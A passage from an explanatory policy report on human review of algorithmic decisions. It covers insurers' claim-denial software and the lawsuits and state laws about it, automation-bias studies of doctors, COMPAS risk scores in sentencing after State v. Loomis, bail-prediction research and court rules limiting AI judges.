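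*Denied by AI* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation for the medical news site STAT, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, whose program predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day, although her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge decided that the insurer owed her for the care it had refused to cover. Walter is not part of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth because it was not her insurer.

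That lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

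On a stay as long as Walter's, 1% is about four hours. A target that staff had to meet only on average would leave more room in individual cases, but it would still punish a coordinator who often found that her patients needed longer. Cigna's directors lacked the time and information to disagree with the program. NaviHealth's coordinators had information from their contact with patients that the program lacked, but their employer gave them a strong reason not to use it.

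UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said that nH Predict is a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both sides could be partly right, because a forecast can be formally advisory and still determine the outcome of most cases if the company judges its staff by how closely they follow it.

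The lawsuit also alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% appealed. The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a later reviewer reversed. Social media posts have called it a "90% error rate" for the AI, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

The US health department's inspector general has better figures. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of them. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, that is 120 denials, of which about 21 were reversed and about 98 were not appealed.

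NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, only slightly more than the overall figure. The report is weak evidence against nH Predict in particular, because it doesn't mention the algorithm and covers admissions, while the lawsuit is mainly about when to end a stay. It is stronger evidence against the initial review, because insurers reversed a large number of denials on appeal even though federal rules already required a physician or another qualified professional to review each medical-necessity denial.

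### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has yet ruled in either lawsuit on whether the doctors' review was adequate. In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim threw out several state-law claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the human-decision requirement at issue comes from the insurer's own promise.

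UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid care coordinators and medical directors, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It can keep the source code secret. The required disclosures are sensible, because a signature on a denial doesn't show what targets the signer had to meet.

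In addition to claiming for lost care, the plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance, because the price included a review process they never got. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. If the plaintiffs win on this theory, the lack of a human decision would count as a loss even for members whose claims a doctor would also have denied.

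In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to disclose their experts for class certification, in which a judge decides whether they may sue on behalf of everyone affected. In late September, HEALTH CARE un-covered described the case as still moving toward certification. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

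The judge in the Cigna case dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the tests or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some plaintiffs continue on two other claims. One alleges that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests, and the other relies on a California statute that reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed professionals. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Arguments about the class will run until March 2027 under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Trial is set for November 30, 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

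### The state laws

Several legislatures have acted faster than the courts. Their laws all keep a person involved in the decision, but they differ in how much of it they leave to software.

| Law | In force from | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent professional decides medical necessity after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. |
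| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly". |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not replace the provider's role in the decision or rely only on group data. |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually and exercises independent medical judgment. |

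Nebraska's standard is the easiest to meet, because a doctor who glances at the diagnosis code before signing can claim that the algorithm was not the only basis. The Texas wording is stricter and, on a strong reading, would forbid a program from even picking out claims for denial, though the law still allows software for administrative support. California describes the reviewer's task most fully. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history, which a director who sees only two codes and a policy cannot do. Like Maryland, California forbids software to rely solely on group data, a provision that is relevant to tools like nH Predict.

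Arizona's law changed a great deal before it passed. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version prohibited the use of AI to deny claims and made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review, which would have put the doctor's own licence at risk. That version also required a provider to review each claim before the insurer could deny it. Under the final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the medical director reviews "the denial", so software or a nurse may already have proposed one. The final law does not mention AI or set a penalty.

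It does forbid the director to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". This wording is better than a ban on AI in one respect, because it also covers recommendations from nurses, contractors, and simple programs that a company could argue are not AI. But it is weak because it doesn't define independent judgment. It sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and it doesn't require the director to open the patient's file.

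Arizona had meanwhile relaxed its signature requirement. According to the compliance company ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, since September 2025 a medical director no longer has to physically sign a written denial of prior authorization, but the insurer must still keep an internal record of who was responsible. The state now requires doctors to exercise more judgment while providing less written evidence of their involvement. That is reasonable if regulators inspect the insurers' records, since the signatures on the PxDx letters proved very little.

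No regulator appears to have punished an insurer under any of these laws yet. Arizona's has been in force only since July 2026, and violations are hard to detect from outside because a denial letter can read the same whether or not the doctor reviewed the case carefully. After ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulators, the regulators wrote that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's existing law. So even before anyone wrote a law about AI, the problem was partly a lack of enforcement.

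State laws also don't cover many of these patients. Medicare Advantage is mostly regulated federally, and when employers pay their workers' claims themselves, federal law exempts them from state insurance rules. These statutes would not have protected Walter or Lokken. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and an algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead does not comply. The inspector general's figures come from June 2024, when those rules were already in force.

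### Whether a required reviewer catches errors

Even if an insurer gave its doctors enough time, they might not catch more of the software's mistakes, because experiments suggest that doctors often fail to notice when a machine is wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer mistakes might be even harder to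 catch, because people would have less reason to stay alert.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, who scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but its physicians could choose whether to consult the chatbot, while an insurer's reviewer usually can't avoid seeing the recommendation.

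Showing clinicians how an AI reached its answer may not be enough for them to catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge why patients in written cases had trouble breathing. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, rose by about 3 points with a good model, and fell by about 11 points with a deliberately biased one. When the biased model also displayed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the researchers' conclusion that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. It also quotes an accompanying editorial's warning that ordinary time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

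*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians received accurate or inaccurate advice about chest X-rays, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. They failed to filter out the inaccurate advice under either label. This supports Arizona's choice to restrict reliance on any source, not just AI.

All these studies measure what happens when the machine is wrong, so they make reviewers look worse than they would over a normal week. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses the wider question of when people and machines do better together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

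Results varied widely around the average. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. In another, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Across the studies, the results followed the pattern that Wilson and colleagues cite, in which adding a person helps only when the AI is not better than the person at the task. A plausible explanation is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Combinations also tended to show losses on tasks that involved making a decision, as an insurance reviewer's work does, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

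The experiments ended in 2023, before the current generation of models, and their results varied widely. Few of them gave the person and the machine the parts of the task each did better. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular arrangement, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer adds accuracy mainly when she knows something the machine doesn't or can do something it can't. By Cigna's account of PxDx, its reviewers usually have no such advantage, but a naviHealth coordinator who has spoken to the patient probably does, which is why the 1% target is so damaging.

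A more advanced model that read the whole medical record would probably make fewer crude mistakes than PxDx, such as refusing a test that had just confirmed the disease. It would also remove much of the reviewer's advantage. But the insurer would still have an interest in denying claims, and a more accurate forecast does not by itself stop it from setting its threshold too low.

### Green's argument against oversight mandates

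Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. He takes evidence like the experiments above to show that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies assign them. A government that adopts a flawed algorithm can still point to the overseer as a safeguard, so the policy helps legitimize a system that people might otherwise reject. When the system does harm, the overseer can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

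Green wrote about governments, but most of his argument also fits insurers. A doctor's name on a letter makes a matching program's result look like a medical opinion. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and a former executive told ProPublica that patients will often grumble and pay. Some of them might have fought harder if Cigna had told them in the letter that a computer had compared two codes. Green's point about blame fits less well so far, because the lawsuits target the companies, not the doctors who signed.

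The mandates also help patients sue, which Green's argument leaves out. The plaintiffs can sue UnitedHealth over nH Predict because the company promised that clinicians would decide, and the California claim against Cigna relies on a statute that reserves the decision for licensed professionals. Without the promise and the statute, the insurers could have automated the denials openly, and the patients would have had fewer grounds to sue. A requirement that an insurer follows only on paper can therefore still help patients, but only years later and only if someone obtains the internal records.

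Defenders of human review can also reply that it failed because insurers gave reviewers too little time or information, or punished them for disagreeing, and that a better process would correct this. The evidence supports part of this reply. In the experiments, training and explanations, two of the remedies companies can most easily adopt, did little to protect doctors from a misleading AI. Giving reviewers more information and independence looks more promising. The reviewer who finally approved van Terheyden's test had read his records and did not work for Cigna. Cigna says its directors will reverse a denial on appeal if they receive information that establishes medical necessity, which implies that the first director often signs without that information.

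People reviewing Medicare Advantage appeals also reverse earlier decisions very often. But appeals are a biased sample, and some reversals may reflect documents that arrived late or an insurer's wish to avoid a dispute. The reversals show that a second review can change the result, but not how often a better first review would have changed it.

Better review would also be expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent four minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 20,000 hours, or about sixty doctors working full time for the two months. Muney objected to manual review because of this cost. To avoid the expense, an insurer would probably pay many of the cheaper claims, so patients could benefit from the rule even if the doctors never became good at catching errors.

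Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review the plan. None of the five state laws requires an insurer to prove that its reviewers catch mistakes. The inspector general came closer by recommending that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, and act on whatever is causing so many reversals. The administrators did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendations.

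## Criminal sentencing with risk scores

A sentencing judge is in a much better position to disagree with a computer than an insurer's medical director is. She can read the whole file and question the offender, and no employer sets her a target for agreeing with the software. Judges often reject recommendations based on risk scores, so uncritical acceptance is not the main problem in the courts. It is less clear whether rejecting them improves the results.

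### Why a judge must impose the sentence

Only a judge can impose a criminal sentence, and she must follow legal rules in deciding it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case on risk scores, sets out that state's rules. The judge must weigh the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public, and explain on the record how these factors led to the sentence. The sentence must also be individualised, which means fitting it to the offender and not only to his type of crime.

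The offender can then appeal. Higher courts usually defer to the trial judge, partly because she has seen how the offender behaves in court, but they can overturn a sentence if she gave no proper reasons or relied on an improper factor such as race. *Due process*, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, also entitles the offender to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the trial judge had relied partly on information that the defence never saw.

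American judges are held accountable mainly by giving reasons and facing appeals, because people generally can't sue them over their rulings. So a signature alone, which is enough on a prescription, would not be enough on a criminal sentence.

Better prediction also settles less in sentencing than in medicine. Judges punish people to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, keep dangerous people away from the public and give offenders what they deserve. A judge with a perfect forecast of who will reoffend would still have to decide what someone deserves for a crime he has already committed. But judges have to predict too, and many find it uncomfortable. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the Wisconsin case, describes risk scores as a potential solution to this anxiety.

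### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the condition that the judge could still consider them when sentencing him.

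The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview, and compares him with people who have similar histories. It rates three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new offence and a violent offence. Loomis's scores were high on all three. When the judge ruled out probation, he cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

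One of Loomis's three grounds for seeking a new sentence was that he could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treats its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that the resulting score was wrong. Checking the answers would help someone like Catherine Taylor, whose background check contained a factual mistake, but not a defendant who has a correct record and suspects that the program gives it too much weight. Loomis's expert witness pointed out that the trial court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

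He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. An offender who has never been violent can get a medium or high violence score because he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision before. The court agreed that letting the score determine the sentence would raise a constitutional problem, but held that a judge who considers it together with other factors has more complete information about the individual. The court noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and it expected judges to use their discretion too. naviHealth, by contrast, punished staff for departing from the forecast.

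Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court found that this makes the predictions more accurate, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. He had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination, so the court did not decide that question.

### What the court allowed

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

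- Northpointe has kept its method of weighing the factors secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- the program compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular checks as populations change
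- Northpointe developed the program for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The court wanted officials to update the warnings as evidence accumulated. A good validation study in Wisconsin could make one warning unnecessary, and a fairer program could do the same for another. The limits on how judges may use the score would remain, because they rest mainly on the purposes of punishment.

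The court held that the judge had made the decision himself. He had said at a later hearing that COMPAS only corroborated his findings, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

This is weak evidence of independence, because the judge was defending his own decision and had already seen the score when he made it. Unlike a radiologist who first reads a scan without the AI, he had not recorded an opinion beforehand. The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may consider the score in deciding whether probation would be safe, but not in deciding whether to impose prison, although ruling out probation often means choosing prison.

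Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her own separate opinion, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would have given appeals courts more to examine than a judge's assurance that the score made no difference. She complained that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

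The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. By then, several legislatures had gone further than Wisconsin in promoting risk scores. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and Washington requires them to consider one if it is available. Neither law requires judges to follow the score. The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list states that use risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Colorado, Illinois and Oregon, in the online appendix to a study of Virginia. In 2019 Idaho barred the makers of pretrial risk assessment tools from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from defendants. This addressed Loomis's complaint about secrecy, but only for tools used before trial.

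### The case for machine prediction

The best-known evidence that a machine could do better than a judge is a 2018 study of bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant must stay in jail or pay money to be free before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or offend again. They trained a program made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

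*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) recounts that the researchers then simulated the outcomes if the program had made the decisions. The program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual standards more consistently.

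### Why missing outcomes matter

A researcher can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Suppose two men have identical records. The judge releases one because his employer vouched for him in court, and jails the other because he threatened a witness. A program that uses only the records gives both men the same score. If the released man stays out of trouble, a researcher who ignores the judge's reason for jailing the other might assume that he would have stayed out of trouble too, and credit the program with a safe release.

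Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using the courts' random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges were more lenient than others, so the defendants they released showed how some of those jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. This doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the researchers tried different assumptions about what the judges might have known.

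Another difficulty is that judges may have aims besides preventing crime. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may think jail would be unjust. The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges must also consider what the offender deserves. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence about bail than about sentencing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a later analysis of the same data, in which Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions with a program's where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing every decision did so depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

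### How overrides can cancel the gain

A simulation like this assumes that the court follows the program in every case. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 defendants come before a court that can jail 300 of them, and that 190 of the 1,000 would commit one offence each if free. Judges working alone jail 90 of those 190, so the other 100 offend. If the court followed the score in every case, it would jail 120 of the 190, and 70 would offend. The predicted gain is therefore 30 fewer offences.

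Now suppose the judges see the score but override it in some cases, while still jailing 300 people in total. Of the 300 who would be jailed on the score alone, 40% would offend if free, compared with 10% of the other 700. If the judges free 100 of the 300 and jail 100 of the 700 instead, choosing no better than chance, they free 40 people who would offend and jail 10 who would. Offences rise from 70 to 100, and the whole gain disappears.

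| Who decides | Future offenders jailed | Offences |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 90 | 100 |
| Score alone | 120 | 70 |
| Judges swap 100 people each way at random | 90 | 100 |
| Judges swap 150 people each way at random | 75 | 115 |
| Judges swap 100 people each way and choose well | 130 | 60 |

With 150 random swaps, the court does worse than it did before it had the score. In the last row, the 100 people the judges free include only 20 future offenders, and the 100 they jail include 30, so the judges and the score together do better than either alone. The third and fifth rows have the same override rate of 20%, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the judges are helping.

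### Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score changed how judges sentenced, but that they often departed systematically from the recommendations. The paper's 2019 version reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. Overall, the researchers detected no improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

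Many of the departures favoured young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less blameworthy. These judges may have recognised the higher risk and accepted it for the sake of a fairer punishment, even though their decisions would look like mistakes if measured by risk alone.

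The discretion that lets a judge show mercy to a teenager also leaves room for bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race also predicted when judges departed from the score, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. The legislature wanted roughly this result, so the judges' discretion seems to have prevented much of the policy's intended effect. But the simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, and this is hard to check because no one observed how they would have behaved if released.

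Kentucky's legislature put more pressure on its judges with a 2011 law that required them to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release the default for people with low or moderate scores unless the judge gave a reason. Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only a little and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) present Kentucky and Virginia as case studies of how much a tool's effects depend on the judges who use it.

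### Two randomised trials

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems because chance determines which judges' decisions involve a score. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and later another in four Utah counties. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of American jurisdictions use for decisions soon after arrest. It is based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and does not use race or gender. A separate local formula turns the result into a recommendation about release and bail.

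In Dane County, a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the researchers used the numbers to decide which cases came with a risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this assignment as essentially random. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return to court.

Random assignment lets the researchers measure the difference in errors between the two groups of defendants, even though some outcomes are missing and the full error rate in each group is unknown. The groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer of the released people offend in one group, the judge must have set bail for more of those who would have offended in that group.

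In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. When the judge and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher. Following the score alone would have meant bail for more people who would not have offended. The researchers also varied how much an unnecessary bail order counted relative to a missed offence, and found no weighting under which the score alone was clearly better than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

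*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the much larger Utah trial, with 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The Utah judges were usually harsher than the score.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First-arrest cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge agreed with the score without seeing it | 70% | about 42% |
| Judge agreed with the score after seeing it | 75.5% | about 48% |
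| Harsher when they disagreed | Usually the score | Usually the judge |

In both Utah and Dane County, seeing the score made judges' decisions match its recommendation more often, by about six percentage points. Judges in Utah became more lenient overall, while the share of defendants given cash bail in Dane County barely changed, at about 25%. When the score recommended releasing a Utah defendant without bail, judges did so about 20% of the time if they had not seen the score and about 28% if they had, so they still rejected most of its recommendations for release.

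It is hard to tell whether the Utah judges were right to be so strict. When judges without the score released people it would have recommended releasing, police rearrested 9.8% of them within two years. When judges set bail against the score's recommendation, the figure was 14.0%. The judges may have noticed risks that the score did not reflect. But bail may also have changed how people behaved afterwards, and defendants in jail had less time to be rearrested. Imai and colleagues caution that the raw rates cannot show how often the judges were correct.

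They also argue that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Bail prevents a crime only when someone would offend without it but not with it. It makes no difference for people who would behave the same either way, and it may even cause others to offend. With a more accurate score, a court could identify high-risk people better and still set bail for the wrong ones.

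The researchers propose a "triage score" that would compare the likely results of each decision, though they have not built one for courts. To turn it into a recommendation, someone would have to specify how bad an unnecessary detention is compared with a crime. Judges now make that trade-off case by case. Officials already settle part of it in advance when they write the local formulas attached to the Public Safety Assessment, which shifts some influence from judges to them.

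### Whether better prediction has moved authority

Judges have so far lost very little authority to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research published mostly between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely on the scores too heavily. One analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

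This record is weaker evidence of how judges would treat a highly accurate system, because the scores in use are not very accurate. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Most such tools use older statistical methods, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

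More powerful software may not help much if its only inputs are a defendant's age, record and charges. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the inputs of the Public Safety Assessment to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. It too was less accurate than the judge, and it would have set unnecessary bail more often. Current models are far more capable, so this is poor evidence about them. They can also read the police affidavits and other documents that the older scores don't use.

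Judges vary in how well they use that extra information. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some of them beat an algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. A model given the case reports might learn to imitate the better judges, which would remove much of those judges' advantage in prediction.

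This would matter most in Utah, where judges make the first decision about bail from documents alone. A program could read everything they read, and they cannot claim to know more from having met the defendant. The remaining reasons to have a judge decide would be that she must answer for the decision and that it involves choosing between liberty and safety. Those reasons are stronger in sentencing, where she must also decide what punishment the offender deserves.

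Even there, *Loomis* would not stop the software's influence from growing. A judge could follow the score in every case and still comply with the ruling by giving other reasons that supported each sentence, and most criminal records contain some. Language models that can draft those reasons would make this easier. The law would have to change before software could fully replace the judge's decision, but software could partly replace it if judges simply came to trust the scores more than they have so far.

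## AI judges and AI arbitrators

A language model can now draft a whole judgment, including the findings of fact, the reasons and the order, but in state courts only judges may decide cases. Parties to private arbitration have more freedom to use AI because they choose their own decision-maker and agree to accept the result, called an *award*.

### What the court rules leave to AI

Courts and lawmakers in several places have written rules on AI judging. Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act guides how courts read the Act but is not binding by itself. China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion to lower courts in December 2022. Colombia's Constitutional Court set out principles in judgment T-323 of 2024, and the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy for its district courts in 2025. The most detailed text is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)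 in Courts, 2026*, a draft the court published in June 2026 and opened to comments until July 15.

| Rule | What it reserves for people | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, recital 61 | "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" | Support judges, for example in researching facts and law |
| China, 2022 | AI may not decide in place of a judge, whatever level the technology reaches | Suggest similar cases and help draft documents, for reference only |
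| Colombia, T-323 | AI may not replace human reasoning in a decision | Help a judge who discloses its use and checks the output |
| Kerala, 2025 | No use of AI to reach "findings, reliefs, order or judgment" | Approved administrative tasks, and translation that a person checks |
| India, 2026 draft | AI stays "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority" | Transcription, translation, research and advice on a case |

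The Chinese opinion is unusual because it directly addresses improvement in AI, so a court there could not argue that a new model has become good enough to replace the judge. But it lets software find the precedents and prepare the document, which leaves a lot of room for software to replace part of the judge's work.

India's draft does the same in more detail. It bars AI from adjudicating or sentencing without a human in the loop, and it requires the judge to treat the AI's output as advice and evaluate the question independently. A program could therefore propose a judgment, which Kerala's policy appears to forbid. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), a blog essay, describes the draft more broadly than its text supports, as forbidding any machine to adjudicate or pass sentence.

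The draft is stricter about prediction. It bans courts from using risk scores for any purpose, including deciding bail, predicting reoffending and assessing whether witnesses are credible, and no authority may relax the ban. Under these rules, an Indian judge could ask a program what sentence fits the offence but could not see a risk score like the one in Eric Loomis's file. This combination is odd because advice on the sentence probably influences a judge more than a risk score does.

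Under the Indian draft, an officer who makes a decision with AI is solely responsible for it, and she may not excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to an opaque system or an invented citation. She must take reasonable care to verify what the AI produced, unless she records her reasons for not doing so. Even then, she would still need to independently evaluate advice on the merits of a case. Unlike Utah's draft law on clinical AI, the Indian draft doesn't disqualify a review because the reviewer had too many outputs or too little time.

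It also encourages the use of AI wherever a judge makes the decision. Every court must look for tools that reduce delays, and an authority that refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons. Each tool still needs approval and a risk assessment.

In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it had ever had a project to build a "robot judge", or even an ambition to start one, although Estonia is often cited as a country that went further. The ministry was correcting a March 2019 *Wired* article, which had reported that it wanted a robot judge for small claims of up to €7,000. It called the article misleading. The ministry was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, such as those for undisputed payment orders. Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that numerous courts around the world have already adopted automated adjudicators or judicial "employees", but the Estonian case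 is a reason to check whether the software in each court decides anything or only handles the paperwork.

### Judges who signed an AI's mistakes

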